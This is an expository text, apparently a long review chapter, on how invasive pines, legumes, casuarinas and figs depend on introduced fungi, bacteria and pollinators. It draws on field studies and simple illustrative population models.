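Deer arrived at about the time that foresters began planting, but decades later soil far from the plantations was still short of fungi, so deer alone had not made up the shortage. Boar reached the island only in 1999, so they can't account for anything that happened before then. In other places they move between 1 and 12 kilometres a day, and Nuñez and colleagues expect them to gradually carry spores to more distant soil, letting the trees spread further. If they are right, fungi in soil far from the plantations should colonise more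 seedlings now than they did in the experiments of the 2000s.

Introduced mammals also carry pine fungi in New Zealand, but they may not spread every fungus they eat. According to the review by Policelli and colleagues, only *Rhizopogon* and *Suillus luteus* grew from the animals' dung, although the animals had evidently eaten fly agarics too.

### Spores that accumulate in soil

Spores and seeds don't have to arrive in the same year. The spores of some pine fungi stay alive in soil for more than six years, so they can build up in a patch of ground until a seed lands. Ecologists call this store a spore bank.

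A calculation with invented numbers illustrates why the lifespan of spores matters so much. Suppose wind and animals add one unit of spores to a patch each year, and a fraction s of the stored spores survives from one year to the next. The spore bank then grows towards 1/(1 − s) units, which is 2 units if half the spores survive each year and 10 if nine-tenths do. If a seedling needs a bank of 8 units to have a good chance of meeting a fungus, the bank reaches that level in the sixteenth year with nine-tenths survival, but never with half.

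Milani, Hoeksema and colleagues (2022), in *Co-invading ectomycorrhizal fungal succession in pine-invaded mountain grasslands*, found evidence of such a bank in Córdoba, Argentina, in grassland that had no ectomycorrhizal fungi before people planted pines. A government tax scheme encouraged plantations of slash and loblolly pine in the 1970s and 1980s, and the trees have been spreading into the grassland since the early 1990s. The team sampled the roots and soil of 25 mature wild pines up to 1,200 metres from the plantations, 15 plantation trees and a few wild seedlings. They also took soil from open grassland at least 16 metres from any pine, to avoid collecting fungal threads from living roots.

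They distinguished 86 types of ectomycorrhizal fungus outside the plantations and 43 inside, mostly by DNA. A type is a cluster of similar sequences, roughly equivalent to a species. They sampled more outside, which partly explains the larger number there, and the difference was not significant at equal sampling effort. Even so, 86 is far more than at Coyhaique, where many of the furthest trees had only one fungus. Open grassland soil contained 22 types at about 150 metres from the plantations and 20 at about 850 metres. *Suillus* and *Rhizopogon* were common at both distances, as was *Sistotrema*, which is not a suilloid fungus. Other fungi, such as *Cortinarius*, were more frequent near the plantations.

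Finding a fungus's DNA in soil is weaker evidence that it is partnering with a tree than finding the fungus on the tree's roots. *Suillus luteus* was the most abundant ectomycorrhizal fungus in the soil samples, but the team did not find it on any of the pine roots. Its spores may have been dead or dormant, or the root sampling may have missed it.

A tree's age affected which fungi grew on its roots more than its distance from the plantation did. *Suillus* and *Rhizopogon* grew mainly on young pines, and *Amanita* on pines older than about eight years. In most pine invasions, including the one at Coyhaique, the furthest trees are also the youngest, so a short list of fungi at the edge may reflect the trees' age as well as the difficulty fungi have in getting there. In Córdoba, old and young trees grow at all distances, so Milani and colleagues could separate the effects of age and distance.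 However, they sampled established trees, so their data leave out any seedlings that died for lack of a fungus.

### What a neighbouring tree supplies

Which fungi a seedling acquires also depends on the trees around it. Moeller, Dickie and colleagues studied this in Douglas fir on New Zealand's South Island (*Mycorrhizal co-invasion and novel interactions depend on neighborhood context*, 2015). They dug up 414 wild seedlings from Douglas fir plantations, native southern beech forest and open grassland. They also collected soil from the same kinds of place and grew newly germinated seedlings in it for eight months in a greenhouse.

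Eighty-three per cent of the wild seedlings had mycorrhizas, with 78 species of fungus between them. Most of the common fungi were introduced, but seedlings under beech were twice as likely as the others to have native fungi. Native fungi had formed more than 90 per cent of the mycorrhizas on some of the seedlings under beech. Only three native fungi appeared in the greenhouse, all widespread species that also occur in Douglas fir's home range. Moeller and colleagues infer that many native fungi can colonise a seedling only while a grown tree nearby feeds them sugar. They did not test whether these fungi benefit the seedling, and some may take its sugar and give little back.

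The greenhouse seedlings also indicated how much inoculum each soil held in the absence of living trees. Fungi colonised about 56 per cent of root tips in plantation soil, 23 per cent in grassland soil and 11 per cent in beech forest soil. Soil from grassland that Douglas fir had already invaded produced more mycorrhizas than soil from uninvaded grassland. The first trees may have added fungi to the soil that later trees could use, or they may have established where the fungi already were. In beech forest, soil from invaded sites produced fewer mycorrhizas than soil from uninvaded sites.

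Moeller and colleagues, citing Collier and Bidartondo's study of English heathland, *Waiting for fungi* (2009), write that tree seedlings can survive for several years without ectomycorrhizal partners, though they grow slowly or not at all. That is longer than the year or two that Hayward and colleagues allow for pines. Pines are native to Britain, but those advancing onto heathland still find few partners in the soil because the heath's dwarf shrubs use another kind of mycorrhizal fungus. Policelli and colleagues list only three fungi, all suilloid, at the front of that invasion, and many more in mature stands.

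### Seeds that animals eat first

A seed has to survive before its seedling can form a partnership with a fungus. Ponderosa pine covers more than 90 per cent of the forestry area in northern Patagonia but rarely invades there. To find out why, Moyano and colleagues measured seed-eating and fungi at the same seven distances from one steppe plantation, ranging from its edge to 200 metres away.

The researchers glued seeds to small sticks, staked the sticks to the ground and counted the missing seeds after 30 days. Along nine lines, they put out fewer seeds with distance from the plantation, to match the natural pattern, and along nine others they put out 20 seeds per square metre at every distance. Beyond the plantation's edge, animals, mostly native rodents, took about 95 per cent of the seeds. At 200 metres, they took every seed, even where there were ten times as many as would occur naturally.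 Losses at the edge were 30 to 40 per cent lower, perhaps because the rodents had more seed than they could eat or because they avoided the bare ground under the pines.

The researchers then grew seedlings in sterilised soil mixed with a little soil from each distance. The share of root tips with fungi fell from about 90 per cent at the plantation edge to about 40 per cent at 200 metres. The number of seeds fell much more steeply, by an estimated fiftyfold over the same distance. Seedlings with soil from 200 metres survived and grew as well as those with soil from the edge, and only seedlings with no fungi weighed less.

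Moyano and colleagues concluded that seed-eaters, not a lack of fungi, were limiting the pines. The evidence supports this conclusion for the first 200 metres. But the seedlings had all the water they could use, so the trial could not detect any help fungi give in a dry season, which Mikola thought was their main benefit. The researchers also acknowledge that fungi may matter more for the rare seed that travels a kilometre.

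### How far the pair can get

A small model helps to combine these pieces. The numbers in it are illustrative and do not describe any real forest.

Suppose that a tree would leave m adult offspring over its lifetime, after losses to seed-eaters, shade and drought, if every seedling met a suitable fungus. Let p be the probability that a seedling meets one, and assume that seedlings that don't will die. The tree then leaves mp adult offspring on average. The population grows only if mp is greater than 1, so p must be greater than 1/m.

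With m = 4, p has to exceed 0.25. Suppose also that the plantation is the only source of spores, and that p declines with the distance x from it, in metres, as

p(x) = 0.8 × 2^(−x/200)

A seedling at the edge has an 80 per cent chance of meeting a fungus, and the chance halves with every 200 metres from the edge. It falls to 25 per cent at 200 × log₂(0.8/0.25), or about 336 metres. A few trees may grow up beyond that distance, but they don't replace themselves.

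If animals carry the spores further, so that the chance halves every 400 metres, the limit doubles to about 671 metres. Extra seed has a smaller effect. With m = 8 and the original halving distance, p only has to exceed 0.125, and the limit moves out by one halving distance, to about 536 metres. In this model, changing how far spores travel multiplies the distance pines can reach, while doubling their offspring only adds a fixed amount to it.

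Seed-eaters reduce m. If they removed 95 per cent of the offspring that would otherwise have survived, m would fall from 4 to 0.2, and the population would shrink everywhere, even with a fungus on every root. This may explain what happened to the ponderosa pines on the steppe. They had fungi at 200 metres, but the fungi could not make up for the seeds that rodents had eaten.

### A minimum number of trees

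The limit of 336 metres holds only while all the spores come from the plantation. Wild pines eventually support mushrooms of their own, and Milani and colleagues therefore describe an older invasion as a patchwork of spore sources. In a patch far from any plantation, a seedling's chance of meeting a fungus then depends on how many pines already grow there. Let P be the number of host trees in the patch and h the number at which the chance is one half:

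p = P/(P + h)

The population grows if mP/(P + h) > 1, or P > h/(m − 1). With m = 4 and h = 30, the threshold is 10 trees. Ten trees give p = 0.25 and exactly replace themselves. Five trees give p of about 0.14 and leave about three successors, so the population is dying out. Twenty trees leave 32 successors.

Ecologists call such a dividing line an Allee threshold, the size below which a population shrinks and above which it grows. The threshold makes it hard for isolated trees to start new populations. A seed that blows far ahead of the others and lands on a few spores may grow into a healthy tree but still leave no adult offspring, because its seedlings find too few spores.

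An existing source of spores lowers the threshold and can remove it. Suppose a plantation, a spore bank or passing boar supply the patch with as many spores as S extra trees would. The probability becomes (P + S)/(P + S + h), and the population grows if P + S is greater than 10. With S = 6, five trees are enough. Once S exceeds 10, a single tree can found a growing population. Pines near a plantation receive this many spores from the start, which may be why fungi seemed to matter so little within 200 metres on the steppe.

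The mutualism equation from earlier, dN/dt = rN − aN² + bMN, leads to the same kind of threshold for a plant that cannot persist alone (r below zero). If the partner lives only on the plant, M rises with the plant's density, say as M = cN. If bc is larger than a, the plant population then grows only when N is greater than −r/(bc − a). With r = −0.1, a = 0.005, b = 0.02 and c = 0.5, the plant's density has to exceed 20. If bc is smaller than a, both species die out whatever their starting numbers.

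In standard models of two species that cannot live apart, even a partnership strong enough for the pair to persist requires them to start above some combination of densities. The models differ in what happens after that. In the linear version above, the plant population grows without limit, a familiar defect of such equations. The formula P/(P + h) avoids part of this problem because the benefit levels off as nearly every seedling finds a fungus, but a realistic model would also need competition for space.

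Field ecologists have borrowed a different model, the theory of island biogeography, which treats isolated stands of host trees as islands. It predicts fewer fungal species on more isolated islands. Peay and colleagues (2012) report that earlier work found this pattern in stands surrounded by vegetation that these fungi can't use. They then measured spores and root colonisation on experimental islands to test whether dispersal causes it. Isolation is a disadvantage in both models, but the island model concerns the number of fungal species, while the threshold depends on whether a seedling finds any suitable fungus at all.

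### Decades between planting and invasion

People often plant pines for decades before anyone notices them spreading. David Read, a British specialist in mycorrhizas, attributed the delay to the time fungal inoculum takes to build up. The models show how a slow build-up could cause this delay.

Soil may need years to collect enough spores. In the spore bank described earlier, where nine-tenths of the spores survive each year, this took 16 years. Doubling the yearly supply would shorten it to 5 years. A newly arrived carrier, such as wild boar, could therefore set off an invasion that looks sudden even though spores had been accumulating for a long time.

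A population just above its Allee threshold also grows very slowly at first. In the model with a threshold of 10 trees, a population of 12 grows to about 14, 17, 25 and then 46 over four generations. If every seedling met a fungus, it would reach 48 in one generation. A generation takes ten years, so the shortage of fungi delays the invasion by about 30 years, and an observer would see little change in the first 20.

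Douglas fir in New Zealand seems to fit this pattern. Moeller and colleagues write that ecologists at first thought it less invasive than pines there because it lacked suitable fungi, and that it became a serious invader after compatible fungi arrived. But the trees also grew older meanwhile, and people planted more of them, which could also explain the change.

Lags may also have causes that don't involve fungi, such as the years trees take to bear seed. In Córdoba, the trees began to spread only ten or twenty years after planting, a lag short enough that their age could explain most of it. Taylor and colleagues (2016) note that pines are more likely to be invasive if they have small seeds, reproduce early and produce large seed crops frequently. All three traits would shorten a lag whether or not fungi were scarce.

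The amount and date of planting also matter. Large plantations came later to South America than to South Africa, Australia and New Zealand, and Simberloff reports a suggestion that South American invasions may lag for that reason alone. Changes in land use could also end a lag. Where cattle or frequent fires kill young pines, removing the cattle or stopping the fires may let seedlings that already have their fungi survive.

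Of these explanations, only Read's predicts that seedlings away from the plantation will be short of fungi during the lag, and that adding inoculum will help them survive. On Isla Victoria, decades after the plantations were established, adding inoculum helped seedlings grow in distant soil. On the Patagonian steppe, the pines hardly spread even though seedlings 200 metres from the plantation had enough fungi.

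By 1994, David Richardson and two colleagues were arguing that suitable fungi had become so widespread in the southern hemisphere that a lack of them was unlikely to hold pines back any longer. Davis and Smaill (2009), in *Mycorrhizal colonisation of exotic conifers in kānuka and mānuka shrublands*, tested a similar idea in Canterbury, New Zealand. They collected soil from 20 stands of native shrubs and grew Corsican pine and Douglas fir in it for 19 weeks. Fungi colonised 56 per cent of the pines and 29 per cent of the Douglas firs. They colonised at least 16 per cent of the pines in every soil, even though one site was nearly 11 kilometres from the nearest pine stand.

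Colonisation tended to fall with distance from the nearest stand, but the trend was not statistically significant. Davis and Smaill then adjusted the distances for the prevailing north-west wind, assuming that it carries spores best. One of the four comparisons, for Douglas fir in soil from kānuka stands, became significant. They chose the weights for each wind direction arbitrarily, so this is only weak evidence that wind mattered. They concluded that a shortage of spores might constrain seedlings far from a source but was ultimately unlikely to stop them establishing.

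The 1994 view therefore holds up fairly well for pines in regions with a long history of planting. It fits Douglas fir less well, because only 7 per cent of its seedlings picked up a fungus in the poorest Canterbury soil, and some South Island plantings had failed for lack of suitable mycorrhizas. Isla Victoria is an exception even for pines, because seedlings there were short of fungi within a few kilometres of plantations about 70 years old. A slow build-up of inoculum is more likely to explain lags in the early decades of planting, or in places that spores still seldom reach, than in districts where pines and their fungi have been shedding seed and spores for a century.

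## Legumes and the bacteria that feed them nitrogen

Most plants in the legume family, which includes peas, clovers, brooms and wattles, rely on soil bacteria much as pines rely on fungi. These bacteria, called rhizobia, live in small swellings on the roots called nodules and fix nitrogen from the air, turning it into a form the plant can use. Rodríguez-Echeverría and Traveset (2015) report in *Putative linkages between below- and aboveground mutualisms during alien plant invasions* that about 80 per cent of legumes host rhizobia, and that these partnerships supply more than 90 per cent of the nitrogen that living things fix on land. Legume seeds don't contain rhizobia, so every seedling has to pick them up from the soil where it germinates.

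### How a nodule forms

A root that is short of nitrogen releases small molecules called flavonoids into the soil. Compatible rhizobia react by making Nod factors, which are short chains of sugar units with a fatty tail. When receptors on a root hair bind the right Nod factor, the hair curls and traps the bacteria. The plant then builds a narrow tube through which the multiplying bacteria enter the root. Meanwhile, cells deeper in the root begin dividing to form the nodule. The bacteria pass from the tube into these cells and start to fix nitrogen. In some legumes, the bacteria enter through cracks in the root instead.

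Fixing nitrogen takes a lot of energy. The bacteria's enzyme, nitrogenase, carries out this reaction:

N₂ + 8H⁺ + 8e⁻ + 16 ATP → 2NH₃ + H₂ + 16 ADP + 16 Pᵢ

The enzyme nitrogenase uses at least 16 molecules of ATP, which carries energy in cells, to convert one molecule of nitrogen gas to ammonia. The bacteria make ATP by burning organic acids that the plant produces from its sugar, and they pass ammonia to the plant in return. Burning the acids requires oxygen, but oxygen destroys nitrogenase. The nodule contains leghaemoglobin, a relative of the pigment in blood, which delivers oxygen to the bacteria while keeping very little of it free. Leghaemoglobin is pink, so a researcher can cut open a nodule and judge from its colour whether it is likely to be fixing nitrogen.

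For this reason, legumes usually form fewer nodules in soil that is already rich in nitrogen. A species that barely needs rhizobia in a fertilised field may be unable to persist without them on poor sand.

Casuarinas, non-legume Australian trees that look rather like pines, have a similar partnership with *Frankia*, bacteria that grow as fine threads. These bacteria also live in root nodules and give the plant ammonia in exchange for carbon compounds. More than 220 plant species in eight families host them, according to *Draft Genome Sequence of the Symbiotic Frankia sp. strain B2*. *Frankia* nodules, unlike those of legumes, are modified side roots, but most plants that have them fix nitrogen at rates comparable to legumes, as Franche, Gherbi and colleagues (2011) note in *New insights in the molecular events underlying actinorhizal nodulation*.

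### Narrow and broad matches

Legumes differ in the flavonoids they release, and rhizobia differ in the chemical groups they attach to their Nod factors. A plant whose receptors bind only one kind of Nod factor has fewer possible partners than a less selective plant. Even a matching strain may form nodules but fix little nitrogen.

Many species in the part of the legume family that includes wattles and mimosas can form nodules with several kinds of rhizobia. *Specificity in Legume-Rhizobia Symbioses* lists 12 species from this group that researchers had examined in at least three studies. Ten of them formed nodules with three or more genera of rhizobia.

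Local bacteria can also gain new hosts by acquiring the genes for forming nodules from other bacteria, including introduced ones. In Panxi, China, soil bacteria appear to have acquired such genes from strains associated with introduced *Leucaena*, a Mexican tree, according to *Horizontal Transfer of Symbiosis Genes within and Between Rhizobial Genera*. In Ontario, Indigenous communities are thought to have introduced the common bean from Mexico before 1250. A recent survey, *Isolation of rhizobia from Ontario soils that are effective at fixing nitrogen*, recovered 11 species of *Rhizobium* from bean nodules. One or more strains may have arrived with the bean and passed their nodule-forming genes to local bacteria.

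### Why rhizobia might constrain invasion

In 2001, the biologist Matthew Parker argued that dependence on rhizobia can constrain legume invasions. Each generation of legumes has to acquire its bacteria again. A newly arrived legume will be short of partners unless soil from its home came with it or it grows where it can use the rhizobia of local legumes. Most rhizobia can partner with only some hosts, so only some local legumes will have suitable bacteria, and those bacteria will be unevenly distributed. Legumes that can partner with many strains, or form nodules even when rhizobia are sparse, should therefore invade more easily.

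Colonizing legumes can relieve the shortage of rhizobia themselves, because the bacteria multiply in the nodules and return to the soil when the nodules die. A patch may have enough rhizobia within a year or two. Parker's argument therefore implies an Allee threshold like the one for pines.

A variation on the earlier pine model shows that whether there is a threshold depends on how well the plant does without rhizobia. In the pine model, seedlings without a fungus died, but a legume without rhizobia may survive on nitrogen already in the soil. Suppose a plant would leave 4 adult offspring if all its seedlings formed nodules and v if none did. If a share p of the seedlings form nodules, the plant leaves v + (4 − v)p adult offspring.

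These numbers are invented, but they show how the effect of a rhizobia shortage could depend on the soil. On poor soil, v might be 0.5, and the population then grows only if p is greater than 1/7. If p rises with the number of plants as it did for the pines, as P/(P + 30), the threshold is 5 plants, compared with 10 for the pines. A shortage could therefore stop an invasion there. On richer soil, v might be 1.2, which removes the threshold, so a shortage only slows the population's growth. With p at 0.1, each plant leaves about 1.5 successors instead of 4.

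### Legumes that use local bacteria

Legumes that people have moved within Australia seem to find partners easily. *Mutualisms are not constraining cross continental invasion success* compared soils from the native and new ranges of four acacias and a related tree. Rhizobia were equally abundant in both. Three of the five species had different rhizobia in their new range, which suggests they had taken up local strains. None grew worse in soil from the new range, and one, *Acacia longifolia*, grew better. But suitable rhizobia were likely to be present in the new range, because Australia has about a thousand native acacias and the soil came from places where the introduced species had already established.

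A plant that can use local bacteria may not do so in the wild. In Californian greenhouse tests, invasive legumes could form partnerships with many of the rhizobia from native legumes, but in the wild the two groups shared very few strains, according to *Invasive legumes can associate with many mutualists of native legumes*.

### Legumes that bring their own

The sensitive plant, *Mimosa pudica*, is a tropical American weed that has invaded India, which also has native mimosas. *An invasive Mimosa in India does not adopt the symbionts* (2013) found that the native species partner with relatives of the rhizobia that other local legumes use, while the invader's partners mostly belong to a distant branch of bacteria. When the researchers tried the native species' rhizobia on the invader, no nodules formed.

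This rules out the native mimosas' rhizobia as the invader's source, but the invader could still have found its partners on another plant or in the soil. Evidence from southern China makes an American origin more likely for most of these partners. Researchers there collected 361 bacterial isolates from two invasive mimosas at 25 locations, and most resembled bacteria from the plants' native range, though one group may be local (*Diversity and Geographic Distribution of Microsymbionts Associated With Invasive Mimosa Species*).

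Australian acacias in Portugal are a clearer case. In 2010, Susana Rodríguez-Echeverría reported rhizobia of Australian origin in the nodules of *Acacia longifolia*, which has invaded the country's coastal dunes. Later work on *Acacia saligna*, also in Portugal, found similar rhizobia there and in Australia. The bacteria could have travelled on the surface of seeds, on the roots of live seedlings or in soil.

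In *Availability of soil mutualists may not limit non-native Acacia invasion*, Wandrag, Birnbaum and colleagues reviewed nine such studies covering 22 acacias, from species that barely persist abroad to some of the most widespread invaders. All 22 formed nodules in the new regions where researchers tested them, and the invasive species did so no more readily than the others. In South Africa, 19 species with very different records of invasion had much the same rhizobia. The reviewers concluded that a lack of rhizobia rarely limits acacia invasion, most likely because people have introduced the bacteria too.

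These results are also evidence against the idea that acacias that are less selective about their bacterial partners invade more. Klock, Barrett and colleagues (2015) found some support for this idea in *Host promiscuity in symbiont associations can influence exotic legume establishment*, but the later comparisons found no difference in selectivity between invasive and non-invasive species.

However, the 22 species are a small and favourable sample. People have introduced almost 400 acacias outside their native ranges. According to Klock and colleagues, about 6 per cent of these became invasive and another 12 per cent naturalised. Researchers have hardly studied the species that never established, which are the most likely to have lacked a partner. Even successful acacias formed fewer nodules in New Zealand and Californian soils where no acacia had grown before. In the New Zealand soils,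 all three species tested also grew less.

### Broom and casuarina where bacteria are scarce

Scotch broom, *Cytisus scoparius*, is a European shrub that has spread to at least 25 American states over about 140 years. In *Growth of an invasive legume is symbiont limited in newly occupied habitats*, Parker, Malek and Parker (2006) tested whether places the shrub had not yet reached lacked its bacterial partners. They planted seedlings in New York and Pennsylvania, more than 100 kilometres from the nearest known wild populations. Half the seedlings received a liquid containing four strains of rhizobia from established broom populations. In the first garden experiment, the other half received the same liquid with the bacteria killed by heat, so nutrients in the liquid couldn't explain any difference in growth.

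That experiment began with 180 seedlings in an old field. Animals, probably voles, killed 103 of them, so the researchers planted replacements and caged the plants. Every inoculated plant formed nodules, while 33 to 45 per cent of the others had none. The next year the researchers planted seedlings in pairs, one inoculated and one not, and 75 pairs survived until harvest. The inoculated plants averaged 68 nodules, compared with 12 on their neighbours. The inoculated plant was heavier in 59 of the pairs, and inoculated plants weighed about twice as much on average.

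The shortage of bacteria was worse elsewhere. The team planted 24 seedlings at each of 13 sites across 160 kilometres, again inoculating half. Only 37 of the 156 inoculated seedlings and 27 of the 156 uninoculated ones survived the season, a difference that could be due to chance. Of the 27 uninoculated survivors, 25 had no nodules. The inoculated survivors weighed more than five times as much as the uninoculated ones.

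Uninoculated broom in the old field had apparently obtained its bacteria from a native legume, *Desmodium canadense*. The closer a broom seedling grew to *Desmodium*, the more nodules it tended to have. DNA tests matched all 25 bacterial isolates from uninoculated broom to the rhizobia of *Desmodium*, and none to those of *Apios americana*, another native legume in the field. As Parker had argued, whether an invader finds a partner can depend on which legumes grow nearby.

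The experiments show that extra rhizobia make young broom grow faster in new places, but not that broom needs them to invade, because the researchers grew the plants for only one season and did not follow them until they set seed. Faster growth may well matter, because in earlier population models for Washington State, differences in seedling growth explained more than any other factor why broom populations grew faster in some habitats than in others.

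Casuarinas also lack partners in many places, but the evidence that this limits their spread is weaker. *Use of Frankia and Actinorhizal Plants for Degraded Lands Reclamation* cites a study which found that they generally don't form nodules outside their home region unless people give them *Frankia* from there. Yet trees of this family have been planted in about 150 countries and have become invasive in Florida and the Mascarene Islands (*Alone Yet Not Alone*). Foresters may have supplied the bacteria, or the trees may have found enough nitrogen in the soil. The lack of nodules is evidence that *Frankia* is scarce, but not that the scarcity stops casuarinas from spreading.

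### A comparison of 3,530 legumes

Not all legumes form nodules, so ecologists can compare those that need rhizobia with relatives that don't. In *Symbiosis limits establishment of legumes outside their native range*, Simonsen, Dinnage and colleagues (2017) compared 3,213 species with rhizobia and 317 without, across 51 regions of the world. They combined a database of which legumes host rhizobia with expert records of where each species is native and where it has been introduced.

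Species with rhizobia occurred in 49.7 per cent fewer new regions on average than species without them, after allowing for differences such as climate zone, size of native range and whether the plants were woody. Among species that had reached at least one new region, the gap was 37.1 per cent. The gap remained when the researchers took account of how closely the species were related, which makes it less likely that some other inherited trait explains it.

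The main difficulty is that people choose which legumes to plant. A species may be missing from a region because it failed there or because nobody took it there, and the records don't distinguish the two. Species with more human uses had reached many more regions. If people preferred legumes without rhizobia, that preference alone could produce the gap.

Simonsen and colleagues dealt with this by counting each species' recorded uses, such as food, forage, medicine and wood, and estimating the gap for species with none. The gap remained for those species. It narrowed as the number of uses rose, and their estimates imply that it reversed between three and four uses. They argued that if human preference were causing the gap, it should be widest among the most useful species.

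This reduces the confounding but doesn't remove it. A tree that people plant along the streets of a hundred cities can have as many listed uses as one grown in a few botanical gardens. The list of uses also includes "weed", so a plant may gain a "use" because it has spread abroad. An experiment could avoid these problems by sowing both kinds of legume in equal numbers.

The comparison also can't show that missing bacteria caused the gap. Rhizobia may have been present but worked poorly because the soil was too dry or acidic, or having to feed them may have put the plants at a disadvantage. Simonsen and colleagues thought the second explanation less likely because other research had found that invasive nitrogen-fixing plants grew better in fertile soil than neighboring invaders that don't fix nitrogen.

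This result is compatible with the acacia studies, because rhizobia may affect which legumes establish but have little effect on which established acacias spread.

### What farmers and foresters spread

Farmers have long known that a legume crop can fail in a new place for lack of the right bacteria. They used to bring in soil from fields where the crop had grown well, and since the 1890s companies have sold them cultures of rhizobia. Foresters also inoculate acacias, several of which failed to form nodules in Asian trials. For casuarinas, they use crushed nodules, soil or leaf litter from beneath trees with nodules, or the bacterium *Frankia* in a liquid or small gel beads.

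This could explain why the most useful species in the global comparison were not at a disadvantage. People who want a crop to succeed have a reason to supply its partner. The bacteria may remain after the crop is gone, because rhizobia can live in soil without a host, unlike most ectomycorrhizal fungi.

Richardson and colleagues warned in their 2000 review that moving such partners around the world was making many ecosystems easier to invade. For acacias, there is good evidence that introduced bacteria have changed the soil. Seedlings formed as many nodules in soil from established acacia populations abroad as in Australian soil, but fewer in soil new to acacias. Non-invasive acacias also grew as well with bacteria from other acacia species as with their own. A single introduction of rhizobia may therefore be enough for many acacias, according to *Cointroductions of Australian acacias and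 their rhizobial mutualists*.

It is less clear whether introduced rhizobia have led to more invasions. In New Zealand, the shortage of rhizobia in new soils reduced the growth of invasive and non-invasive acacias alike, so it didn't explain which species had spread. The acacia studies also can't distinguish the bacteria that foresters supplied on purpose from those that arrived by accident. The effect of an inoculant also depends on whether it matches the plant, since a strain for clover may do nothing for broom. A better test would compare the spread of the same wild legume from similar sites with and without a history of inoculation.

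Recent work suggests that the quality of the partnership matters too. The garden lupin is a North American plant that has become invasive in Europe. *Soil microbiota promote the success of the perennial legume Lupinus polyphyllus* found that soil microbes helped its invasive populations more than its native ones. Soil microbes include fungi and disease organisms as well as rhizobia, so rhizobia may not account for the whole difference. Where legumes spread with effective rhizobia, the nitrogen they add to the soil can also help other invasive plants that don't fix their own.

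## Figs, honeybees and other pollinators

A plant with the right fungi or bacteria on its roots can grow well and still leave no offspring if nothing pollinates its flowers. Figs are especially at risk of this outside their native range, because the generalist insects that pollinate most introduced plants can't pollinate figs.

### How a fig and its wasp reproduce

A fig is a hollow ball with hundreds of tiny flowers on its inner wall. Only wasps a couple of millimetres long pollinate it. A female enters through a small hole in the end of the fig, carrying pollen from the fig where she hatched. She pollinates some flowers, lays eggs in others and dies inside. Each larva feeds on one flower. A few weeks later the young wasps emerge and mate, and the females pick up pollen and fly off to find another fig, as *Non pollinator fig wasp impact on the reproductive success* describes.

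*Restructuring of a mutualism following introduction of Australian fig trees* (Morgan, Sutton and colleagues, 2018) reports that each of the more than 750 fig species has one to five species of pollinating wasp, often just one. The partnership is obligate on both sides, because the tree needs the wasp to set seed and the wasp can't breed anywhere else. Gardeners can still grow the tree from cuttings.

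The wasps also need a good number of trees. In many figs, all the flowers on one tree are ready at about the same time, while other trees are at different stages. According to *Population biology of figs*, wasps leaving a tree therefore find no receptive figs on it and have to reach another tree within their short lives. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each tree has receptive figs 5 per cent of the time. With ten other trees in range, the wasps have a 40 per cent chance that at least one is receptive. With 50 trees, the chance is 92 per cent. A few scattered fig trees may therefore be unable to support a wasp population, but streets lined with one species across a city probably can.

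### Florida, Hawaii and New Zealand

People have brought more than 60 species of fig to southern Florida as ornamentals. Nadel, Frank and Knight (1992), in *Escapees and Accomplices*, reported that three had become weeds: *Ficus altissima*, the banyan (*F. benghalensis*) and the laurel fig (*F. microcarpa*). A different species of immigrant wasp was routinely pollinating each one. The wasps had arrived long after planting figs came into fashion. Ramirez cites a 1987 report that two foreign fig wasps had become established in Florida in the previous few years. The laurel fig has since escaped from cultivation in 12 Florida counties, according to the Institute for Regional Conservation's *Element Stewardship Abstract*.

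This is stronger evidence than most before-and-after accounts of invasions because the figs without wasps grew in the same region as the three that spread. Gardeners may have planted those three more often, which would help a wasp find them, but without a pollinator the trees would have produced no seeds, however many were planted. To spread, they also needed birds to carry the seeds and suitable places for them to germinate.

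In Hawaii, people released fig wasps on purpose. The wasp that pollinates the Australian Port Jackson fig (*F. rubiginosa*) was established locally a year after its release. The laurel fig became an aggressive invader there after its pollinator was introduced. In California, the laurel fig's wasp turned up in 1994, and the tree then naturalised.

New Zealand offers a comparison between two Australian figs. Landcare Research's *Flora of New Zealand Naturalised Pteridophytes, Gymnosperms, Dicotyledons* (1988) records that the Port Jackson fig had its wasp, seeded freely and had recently naturalised in Auckland. The Moreton Bay fig (*F. macrophylla*) also grew in northern gardens, but it had no wasp and couldn't reproduce from seed. Its wasp arrived later, and Schneider reports in *New Zealand Geographic* that until then people had grown the tree in New Zealand only from cuttings.

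The wasps may have crossed the Tasman Sea without human help. The *Flora* calls the Port Jackson fig's wasp introduced, but Gardner and Early argued in 1996 that it probably arrived by natural long-distance dispersal, which for such a small insect means drifting on the wind. If so, people brought the tree but not its partner, and this isn't strictly a co-introduction. Morgan and colleagues predicted that the wasp in New Zealand would be the only one of the tree's five pollinators that occurs throughout most of the tree's range in New South Wales. Finding that species in New Zealand would be consistent with arrival on the wind, but also with arrival from Sydney in a crate of plants.

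Natural arrival is much less plausible for Spain and California. Morgan and colleagues sequenced DNA from 97 wasps collected from Port Jackson figs in mainland Spain, Tenerife and San Diego. All belonged to one of the five Australian pollinators, and they had almost no genetic variation. A few founders, perhaps from a single shipment, may therefore have been enough to restore the partnership. The team found none of the 20 or more non-pollinating wasp species that live in these figs in Australia. Many such wasps destroy seeds or kill pollinators, so the fig and its pollinator may reproduce better abroad.

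### Pollination by the wrong wasp

The match between figs and wasps is not perfect. Ware and Compton reported in 1992 that *Ficus lutea* trees planted outside their natural range in South Africa were pollinated by wasps that normally belong to other figs. *Fig wasps (Hymenoptera, Chalcidoidea, Agaonidae, Pteromalidae) associated with Asian fig trees* reports that two South African pollinators occasionally breed in the laurel fig, though only in very small numbers.

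A stray wasp is a poor substitute for a fig's usual pollinator. It carries pollen from the fig where it hatched, so if that was another species, any seeds will be hybrids. To supply the tree regularly with its own species' pollen, the wasp must also breed in its figs. Florida offers a rough test of how often this works, because it has two native figs with their own wasps. Dozens of introduced figs have grown within reach of those wasps, yet the only introduced species that Nadel and colleagues listed as weedy were the three whose own pollinators had arrived. In practice, wasps that both pollinate an introduced fig and breed in it have nearly always come from the fig's native range.

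### Red clover before bumblebees

Settlers in New Zealand sowed red clover to feed their livestock. They had kept honeybees since 1839, but a honeybee's tongue is too short to reach the nectar easily in red clover's deep, tubular flowers. New Zealanders therefore imported bumblebees in 1885 and again in 1906 to pollinate the clover. Four British species established themselves, and two now live throughout the country (Goulson 2003, *Effects of Introduced Bees on Native Ecosystems*).

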